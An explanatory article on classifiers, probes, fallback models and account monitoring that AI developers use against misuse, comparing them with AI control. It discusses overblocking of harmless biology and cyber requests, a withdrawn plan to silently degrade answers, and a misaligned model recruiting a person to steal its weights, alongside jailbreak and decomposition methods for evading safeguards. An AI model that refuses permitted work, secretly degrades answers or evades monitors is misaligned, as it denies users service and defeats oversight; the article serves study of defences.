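# Safeguard classifiers and usage monitoring against AI misuse, and what they share with AI control

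## What these safeguards are and why they are compared with AI control

Companies that offer large AI models to the public protect them against misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm against its developer's wishes. Developers worry most about models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. They train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the remaining protection comes from safeguard classifiers, separate models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Developers also use staff and software to monitor accounts for patterns of abuse, and they ban offenders and publish their findings.

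These safeguards work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who can download a model can run it without the filters. An adversary can also switch to a developer with weaker protections, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for managing severe risks. The plan also covers the risk that a model itself works against its developer. Research on how to use such a model safely is called AI control, and many of its methods closely resemble those for catching malicious users.

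### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user with no training in chemistry asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. The oldest obstacle is the model's own training. After the model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further on feedback from people or other AI systems that rewards it for refusing such requests. The model will then usually refuse a plainly worded question. A determined user then tries a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent.

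A classifier also checks the request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic generates the classifier's training data from a constitution, a set of written rules on what content is harmful or harmless. In the paper's example, content on purifying restricted chemicals counts as harmful, while high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals count as harmless. If the classifier rates a request as suspicious, it flags the exchange as possibly harmful. A flag may lead to a block, a further check or later review.

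Some developers do the first check with an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model already computes as it processes words, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

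If the request gets through, the system keeps checking while the model writes. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues estimates, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. It cannot take back what the user has already seen, so the classifier has to assess the answer before it is complete. The safeguard also depends on the software around the classifier. In one round of testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the content.

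An answer can also look harmless alone but plainly harmful next to the question that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 system, therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with its request. It uses a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. A harmless question flagged by the first classifier gets a second check instead of a refusal. This helps because every classifier has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, and with very many users even a small rate annoys many people.

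A user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition. A check on a single exchange has little evidence of this kind of misuse. Account-level detection has more, because it looks for patterns across many exchanges from one account or from linked accounts. It can run after the fact, and people can take part in it; Shah and colleagues include manual auditing among the ways to detect a threat actor. Even so, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, that some forms of misuse remain hard to detect by monitoring users.

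Developers can respond to what reviewers find by closing the user's account or, as Shah and colleagues suggest, by narrowing access for a user who often triggers the monitors. Bengio and colleagues warn that such enforcement can inadvertently hinder beneficial safety research, since a researcher who probes a model for weaknesses may look much like an abuser.

The last layer is the threat-intelligence report, in which a developer publishes an account of misuse that it found and disrupted. One example is Anthropic's November 2025 report on what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. By the time a developer has misuse to report, the earlier layers have failed at least in part, but other companies, governments and likely victims can learn from the account.

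Bengio and colleagues call this arrangement defence-in-depth, which they define as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain if one fails. How much the extra layers help depends on how independent they are. If three checks each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through. Real systems presumably fall in between. A classifier adapted from a language model may share some blind spots with the language model it guards. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that activation probes and text-reading classifiers pick up partly different signals, and that the two together outperformed either alone.

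### Why developers added separate classifiers

Developers stopped relying solely on the model's own refusals because, according to Kramár and colleagues, current training techniques are not robust enough. Bengio and colleagues reach the same judgement from the wider literature. They add that developers still cannot fully prevent models from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes.

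Sharma and colleagues ran automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including novel ones, against a Claude system with and without classifiers. The system refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. The prompts were built to defeat refusal training, so the model without classifiers would not necessarily have answered 86% of plainly worded questions about chemical weapons. The 95% figure probably overstates the protection against human attackers, because an automated test runs through a prepared set of attacks, while a person who is blocked will try something else.

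Such a person is an adaptive attacker, one who changes approach in response to what the safeguards block, and separate classifiers do not solve the problem. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Their domain is hard because a request for help breaking into a system can look almost the same as a request for help defending it. Their probes also check only the user's input. Anthropic has had more success in the weapons field with classifiers that check both sides of the exchange, but it acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Classifiers are better understood as a way to make misuse slower, harder and more visible.

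A safeguard that sometimes fails may still be very useful against the worst harms, because of the kind of help an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise needs reliable help, because they cannot tell a correct scientific answer from a wrong one. The help also has to cover nearly all of the many steps in making a weapon, and each step requires specific, detailed answers rather than general knowledge. A jailbreak that works on one question therefore gives such a person little. The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field, because it effectively removes the model's safeguards. An imperfect safeguard can still hinder universal jailbreaks. The argument is weaker for an expert who lacks only one piece of knowledge, and weaker still for harms that require only one good answer.

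Because the classifier is separate from the main model, the developer can respond to a new threat by changing the constitution, generating fresh training data and retraining only the classifier. The classifier can also be small, since it has only one job. Another approach is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the main model, but Shah and colleagues write that this has so far remained technically elusive and may damage legitimate uses too much. Filtering the training data has shown promise, according to Bengio and colleagues, but it is costly and makes errors, and whether a text is harmful often depends on context, since a virology paper that helps a vaccine researcher could also help someone planning an attack.

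### From moderation filters to standard practice

Websites and social networks had long used filters to screen users' posts and comments before chatbots existed. *Llama Guard* (Inan et al., 2023) brought the idea to conversations with AI. Its filter, developed by researchers at Meta, is a language model that checks both the user's input and the assistant's output. Other research groups published similar classifiers in 2023 and 2024.

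Constitutional Classifiers, which followed in January 2025, were trained on data generated from written rules and tested at length against paid human attackers. The first version that Anthropic considered fit for deployment added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic it refused. Both increases are noticeable in a commercial product, but developers had a reason to accept them. Bengio and colleagues recount that during 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. In its August 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google acknowledged that the model gave users some real help at some stages of some paths to harm.

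Industry documents from 2025 show that the use of these safeguards was spreading but still immature. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists classifiers and end-user monitoring among the measures that members were using or researching, and calls the whole set nascent. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) adds that technical safeguards need complementary measures in wider society. By November, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that developers were adopting defence-in-depth across training, deployment and later monitoring.

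In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a design that combined probes with cascades. Anthropic reported that its new system added roughly 1% to the computation required. By then Kramár and colleagues were calling separate monitors standard for frontier models, the most capable ones. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists monitoring with four other current practices: filtering training data, further training of the finished model, control over who gets access, and evaluations before release. Calling monitors standard means only that they exist. How well they work across real uses is harder to establish, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about them.

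### The parallel with AI control

AI control is research on staying safe while using a model that may be trying to cause harm. Researchers assume the worst of the model and design the system around it to prevent harm or catch it in time. They need not believe the model is hostile, but they don't want safety to depend on the hope that it isn't. Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy, and borrow from computer security by limiting access, keeping logs and watching for unusual behaviour. *AI Control*, a 2023 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, combined a strong model that the developer does not trust with a weaker, trusted model and trustworthy but expensive human oversight.

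Researchers in both fields have noted the similarity between misuse safeguards and AI control. Kramár and colleagues discuss misuse monitors alongside control work, and note that control has focused more on misbehaviour by the model than by the user. Shah and colleagues derive control evaluations from misuse tests. In a misuse test, a red team (people whom the developer asks to attack its own system) plays the malicious user. In a control evaluation, the red team instead prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm, and the evaluation measures how far the model gets. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules in a constitution could adapt their classifiers to threats from misaligned models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the aim of such safeguards as building "scalable and hardened things on top of an unsafe model", a description that fits control equally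 well.

| | Safeguards against misuse | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is untrusted | The user | The main model |
| Who monitors | Safeguard classifiers, activation probes, human reviewers | Weaker trusted models, activation probes, human overseers |
| What is scarce | Computing power, reviewers' time, harmless users' patience with false alarms | Trusted human oversight, computing power for the stronger monitors |
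| What happens on detection | The system blocks or stops the answer or passes it to a costlier check; the developer may restrict or close the account | The system stops the action or passes it to a stronger monitor or a person, who corrects it |

How much this resemblance matters depends on where one thinks the danger comes from. On a misuse-only view of risk, people supply the harmful goals, and the model supplies knowledge and skill but has no dangerous aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues cite documented misuse of AI in scams, fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. Neither they nor Shah and colleagues adopt the misuse-only view, however, and both groups also plan for models that act against their developers' intentions. Shah and colleagues mention a case that doesn't fit neatly into either category, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights,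 the numbers that make up the model.

Someone who holds the misuse-only view cannot expect better alignment to solve the problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper on very capable future systems, argues that alignment techniques may raise the risk of misuse, because they make it easier for people to fit a system's behaviour to their own preferences, good or bad. It distinguishes users who turn an aligned system to harmful ends from designers who build or modify one for their own malevolent goals. Safeguard classifiers and account monitoring address misuse by users but offer little protection against designers, who can switch them off.

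AI control was originally designed to guard against models that pursue harmful goals of their own. If all harmful goals come from people instead, its techniques would be useful only if they also work when the untrusted party is the user. If they do, a developer can justify building them without first settling the dispute over what goals models might have. But the techniques may not transfer, because a developer can inspect, retrain and extensively test its own model before release, whereas it knows most of its users only by what they type.

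## Deciding what to block, what to watch and who gets access

For each kind of harm, a developer has to choose what happens when a request looks dangerous. It can block the request at once, send it to a less capable model (a fallback), or allow the answer and review the exchange later. It can also offer trusted access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A developer can combine these responses, so two people who type the same question may get different answers.

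### What the choice depends on

Developers need to act before the user sees an answer when the harm could be severe and irreversible, such as the release of a pathogen, which nobody can recall. They can rely on later review when harm builds up slowly or can be repaired. For example, if a user has a model write scam emails, the developer can close the account once the pattern is clear, and a bank may recover some of the money.

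The more legitimate use a subject has, the weaker the case for blocking it. Suppose one in 100,000 questions about viruses came from someone planning an attack. Blocking the whole subject would turn away 99,999 harmless questions to stop that one. Very few people have a good reason to ask for working ransomware, so blocking those requests does little harm.

It also matters whether the harm needs one answer or many. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its most capable broadly released model, that it is less concerned about a single biology answer getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated help across many steps. Cyberattacks can fit either case. An attacker can use decomposition to spread an attack over several sessions or accounts, so OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations and campaigns. But a single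 exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can do great damage if the software is widely used, so OpenAI also tracks failures on single tasks that would give an attacker an important step.

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed set of choices about cybersecurity for its model Claude Fable 5. It trains the model's safeguard classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
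|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
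| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic prohibits the activities in the top row because they help attackers far more than they help defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading security software. The activities in the high-risk row are harder to handle because security professionals do them every day, and a hired tester and a criminal may type exactly the same request. The two differ in who they are and whose permission they have, and a classifier cannot reliably determine either from the text. A better classifier would not solve that problem, so developers turn to trusted access.

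Anthropic also bases its limits on finding flaws on what other models can do. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, since defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. It wants the request blocked if only Fable 5 could find the flaw. The boundary should therefore move as other developers' models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

The blocks in the low-risk row come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a set of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

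### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new Mythos class of models too dangerous for general release. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with classifiers around it.

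Those classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on a stronger model's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable 5's place, and the user sees a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic calls this a far better experience than an outright refusal. Someone whose harmless question is flagged still gets a competent answer, and an attacker gets no more than the older model can provide.

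The arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Anthropic also chooses the fallback model by subject. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, updated since the launch, lists the newer Opus 5 for biology and chemistry but keeps Opus 4.8 for offensive cyber techniques.

The launch rules for biology and chemistry were much broader than the rules for earlier models. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though Anthropic had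 not explicitly trained the Mythos-class models for the task. Researchers need such predictions to design gene therapies, but someone could also use them to design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session may contain many requests, and the figure includes justified flags as well as mistaken ones. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or exploits. People in the affected fields had a very different experience. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, shows a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or Opus answered them instead.

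Text that the user never typed can also trigger fallback, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, and it may switch again if the original request is still in the conversation. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. It limits these charges to biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, where its false-positive rates are lowest, but users flagged by mistake in those areas still pay.

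At the same time, Anthropic expanded its after-the-fact review of traffic. It began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers. It wanted the data partly to catch attacks that run across many requests and partly to find false positives. Some independent testers responded by withholding their private test questions. Anthropic later designed a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the successor model with no data retention, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

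### The same model for checked users

On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic also offered Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A vaccine researcher has no obvious need to write exploits, and removing only the safeguards for a participant's own field limits what a dishonest or careless participant can do.

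The arrangement has since become more formal, although Anthropic suspended access to both models for a period. Security teams and life scientists can now apply through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version. The page also gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance on one kind of work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the publicly available Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Even when the averages are this close, the safeguards can still completely block the few people whose whole job falls inside the restricted area.

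### The limits that users would not have seen

Fable 5's launch documentation also described a restriction meant to stop people from using the model to develop competing frontier language models. Anthropic planned to quietly make Fable 5's answers to such requests less useful, rather than refuse the requests or send them to Opus. It might rewrite the user's prompt, slightly adjust the model's weights, or add steering vectors, which are numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

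The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model properly or use it for research in the public interest. Lambert also objected to the secrecy, because he considers a model misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notifying its user.

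Anthropic backed down on the evening after the launch, announcing that requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. It also said that developers who connect to the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had chosen hidden limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, because an attacker who sees a fallback knows that the last wording triggered it and can try another. Making a visible safeguard withstand this takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests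 while it improved the classifiers.

Thezvi accepts the technical reasoning but not the plan. If users know that a developer sometimes alters answers in secret, they may suspect interference whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. The limits might affect 0.03% of requests but make users doubt the answers to 3%. Anthropic damaged the trust the plan depended on by placing the disclosure deep in a 319-page document and presenting the measure purely as a matter of safety.

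Hidden limits also make a classifier's mistakes harder to find. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken fallbacks and uses the reports to tune its classifiers, but a user who is given a worse answer without being told doesn't know there is anything to report. The claim of very few false positives would then have rested on Anthropic's own measurements, and outsiders would have had little chance to find the errors. For a safeguard that affects paying customers and independent researchers, this seems a stronger objection than the number of requests involved.

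### Ordinary biology questions

The biology safeguards caused less outrage but affected far more people. The day after the launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to the Understanding AI article. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking became a running joke, but users also reported that harmless requests had stopped sessions mid-task.

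Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives. Building a precise classifier first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with a crude one and refined the classifier afterwards.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

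Anthropic made the change and measured the 85% fall in fallbacks itself. The fall suggests that most of the biology requests blocked at launch were ones that Anthropic considers safe to answer. It doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, or whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A cleaner line is hard to draw because a capable attacker can describe dangerous work in the same terms as legitimate research. Anthropic gives two examples of such research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components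 of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and it attributes part of the improvement to a decision to let the model find software flaws, though not write exploits for them. That part of the improvement came from allowing more requests, not from a classifier getting better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

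### OpenAI's tiers for cyber work

OpenAI also gives vetted users more cyber help than the general public, but it relies more on distinguishing between users and less on a substitute model. Its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, removes the system-level guardrails that screen cyber requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained for security work to teams that write exploits or test defences by attacking them.

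OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference on these requests because the general model had itself learned to refuse them. To help trusted experts, OpenAI had to train a model that refuses less. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same model with safeguards lifted, so Anthropic presumably relies more on outer guardrails for cyber requests.

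In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely to paying customers, with the full cyber safeguards in place. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could help with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers received access for advanced cyber work, which OpenAI planned to extend through Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Blue access raised Astra's completion rate on tasks in finding,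 analysing and patching flaws to 100%.

OpenAI can also restrict accounts it assesses as higher risk by switching Astra to a more conservative setting, which refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow. This spares ordinary users some of the refusals they would get if the strict rules applied to everyone. But a mistaken assessment could deny a legitimate security researcher help that other users still get.

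Looser access needs stronger identity checks because trusted accounts are worth stealing. OpenAI's threat model includes both stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. Daybreak applicants verify their identity and make legal declarations about their use. OpenAI monitors what they do afterwards, and since 1 September 2026 it has required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make stolen passwords much less useful.

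OpenAI said in advance that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The model's own refusals in biology show a small trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Astra scored 0.998 for handling severe biology prompts safely, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for not refusing harmless ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

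### The argument over strict early limits

Supporters of strict limits argue that a mistaken fallback only wastes someone's time, while a missed request could contribute to a biological attack. They also prefer to start strict, because a developer can loosen a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did for biology, but cannot take back what an attacker learned before it tightened the filter.

Thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 with heavy safeguards was Opus for every request, not the Fable 5 without safeguards that many frustrated users compare it with. On that view, a user who loses Fable 5 in 5% of sessions is better off than one who never gets it. This arrangement works well for a programmer or a lawyer, but a virologist gets almost nothing from the release because the older model answers nearly every question that matters to them.

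Researchers object that strict limits hinder the people who could reduce the danger. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He wants all defenders to be able to check their own systems as fast as attackers can. Independent evaluators also complain that they cannot examine a model that keeps redirecting their questions to another one.

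How strong the objection is depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of the alternatives. A block mostly handicaps defenders if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but otherwise it gives defenders time to fix flaws and build protections. Anthropic's rule for finding software flaws follows this reasoning, but its block on professional biology was much less selective.

Trusted access should ease the conflict if it arrives soon and reaches enough people. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers would be able to join its biology programme within weeks. In August it was still promising to close the gap for professional biologists. Later, in an announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic reported that it had enrolled the first participants, while other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models.

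## Training a classifier from written rules

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, it rewrote the constitution before retraining the classifier. That order follows the method Sharma and colleagues published in 2025, in which language models turn the constitution's written rules into training examples. With this method, a developer doesn't need a collection of real conversations about chemical weapons, which would be hard to gather and risky to keep.

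### From rules to a trained model

Anthropic's published example constitution covers chemical weapons. The harmful half lists the stages of making and using such a weapon, along with ways around export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless half is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and water treatment, and everyday subjects such as gardening and game theory. It also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, the only subject this classifier is meant to detect. Some terms, such as "purification" and "scaling up production", appear in both halves, referring to restricted chemicals in the harmful half and to natural gas and farming in the harmless half.

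A language model then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to each request. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model for this, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse, because an ordinary model would refuse to write much of the data. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so another model filters out those texts. If they stayed in the data labeled as harmful, the classifier might learn to flag refusals.

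Real users write in many languages and styles, and some disguise what they want. Anthropic therefore uses software to translate the training examples, paraphrase them, change the surrounding instructions or add known jailbreak techniques, while keeping the examples' meaning. Sometimes it combines several of these changes. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust. More training data and larger classifiers also helped.

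Labelling takes little extra work because each text gets its label from the category and instruction used to generate it. The 2025 paper describes no step in which people label the examples by hand. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, however, the text keeps the wrong label unless a later check catches the error.

Anthropic also trains the classifier on ordinary harmless requests and answers, so that the training data covers more than the subjects in the constitution. It collected these examples from outside contractors instead of using its customers' conversations.

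The last step is fine-tuning, in which Anthropic further trains an existing language model on the labelled examples. For the chemical-weapons system it used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it protected. The classifiers worked best when they started from a version of Haiku trained only to predict text, with no training in helpfulness or safety. Sharma and colleagues suspect that safety training interferes because it teaches the model a different definition of harm. For example, a model that already treats all talk of explosives as dangerous would have to unlearn this before it could apply a narrower rule.

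### Why the harmless examples need hard cases

Two requests about arson can share most of their vocabulary even though only one is for help with a crime. For example, a student might ask how fire investigators can tell that someone started a fire deliberately, while another user asks how to start a fire that investigators will take for an accident.

Suppose the training data contain the arsonist's question, while all the harmless examples are recipes and homework. A classifier could label every example correctly by flagging any mention of deliberate fires, but it would then block questions from investigators, insurers and crime novelists. Adding more recipes wouldn't help, because the classifier already labels them correctly. Adding the student's question would help, because that rule would mislabel it, so the classifier would have to learn something about the user's purpose. This is the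 main reason to think that harmless examples close to the boundary are more useful than easy ones.

Good harmless examples also help a classifier catch harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless rules, keeping the general pool of harmless text in both cases. Including the generated examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. A developer has to keep a classifier from flagging many harmless users, so if it confuses students with arsonists, the developer has to make it less sensitive, which causes it to miss more arsonists.

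This result supports writing detailed harmless rules, but it doesn't show that the examples nearest the boundary matter most. In another test, the researchers separately removed harmless chemistry, harmless non-chemistry and harmful non-chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, but no single group mattered most for both the input and the output classifier. The case for giving boundary examples special value therefore depends more on the argument about shortcuts than on direct measurement.

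The classifiers still have trouble telling difficult but legitimate science from harmful requests. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder specialist questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the errors seem to come from small models' limited ability in chemistry, which better training examples alone may not fix.

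Training examples can also be too close to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic improved an earlier prototype by adding training data generated by having a model invent attacks. It left such data out of the chemical-weapons system because the examples meant to be harmless were so similar to the forbidden categories that they interfered with training. A useful boundary example should resemble a harmful request but be clearly harmless.

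### HaloGuard's rules for both sides

Anthropic has kept its classifiers private. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies the same approach to two classifiers that anyone can download. They have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and both check only the user's input. Astroware began by writing rules for what the classifiers should and shouldn't flag, whereas developers of many earlier open classifiers started with existing examples and sorted them into roughly 9 to 14 categories.

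The rules are in 46 files, which contain 2,940 narrow subcategories. Twenty-nine files cover harms, ranging from biological weapons to copyright infringement, and also describe the legitimate uses closest to each harm. The other 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and creative writing. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate uses and the uses a classifier would most easily mistake for it. For example, the arson rules list "accelerant" as one of the shared words and forensic fire investigation as one of the uses easily mistaken for arson.

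Astroware writes a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory. The counterpart covers the same topic with much of the same vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or clinical work. Astroware's software will not build the dataset if a counterpart is missing. Astroware also adds disguises such as role-play and unusual formatting to both harmful and harmless examples, so that the classifier does not learn to treat the disguise itself as proof of harm. In 2025, Anthropic instead trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the content. This rule is harder to get around but will also stop some people with harmless reasons for using a code.

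*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positives. A boundary false positive is a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one, like the student's question about arson. A baseline false positive is an everyday request that the classifier flags because of something irrelevant, such as an aggressive tone or odd formatting. Training on near-boundary examples corrects the first kind, and training on a wide range of ordinary text corrects the second. The final set has about 1.26 million examples, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but near a boundary, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

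Astroware compared its classifiers with eight other open classifiers on seven public test sets. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches. A perfect score is 100.

| Test set | HaloGuard, 0.8 billion parameters | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 |
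| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 88.9 |
| Average | 90.9 | 87.0 |

Across these tests, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. This is strong for its size, since some of the other classifiers have up to 27 billion parameters. But its largest leads came on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and Astroware had modeled the style of its training data on other parts of both collections. Astroware kept the test questions out of the training data, but familiarity with the style may still have helped. The larger HaloGuard model averaged about 92. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two conflicting pairs of error rates for it, so it is unclear whether the extra size mainly reduces missed harm or false positives.

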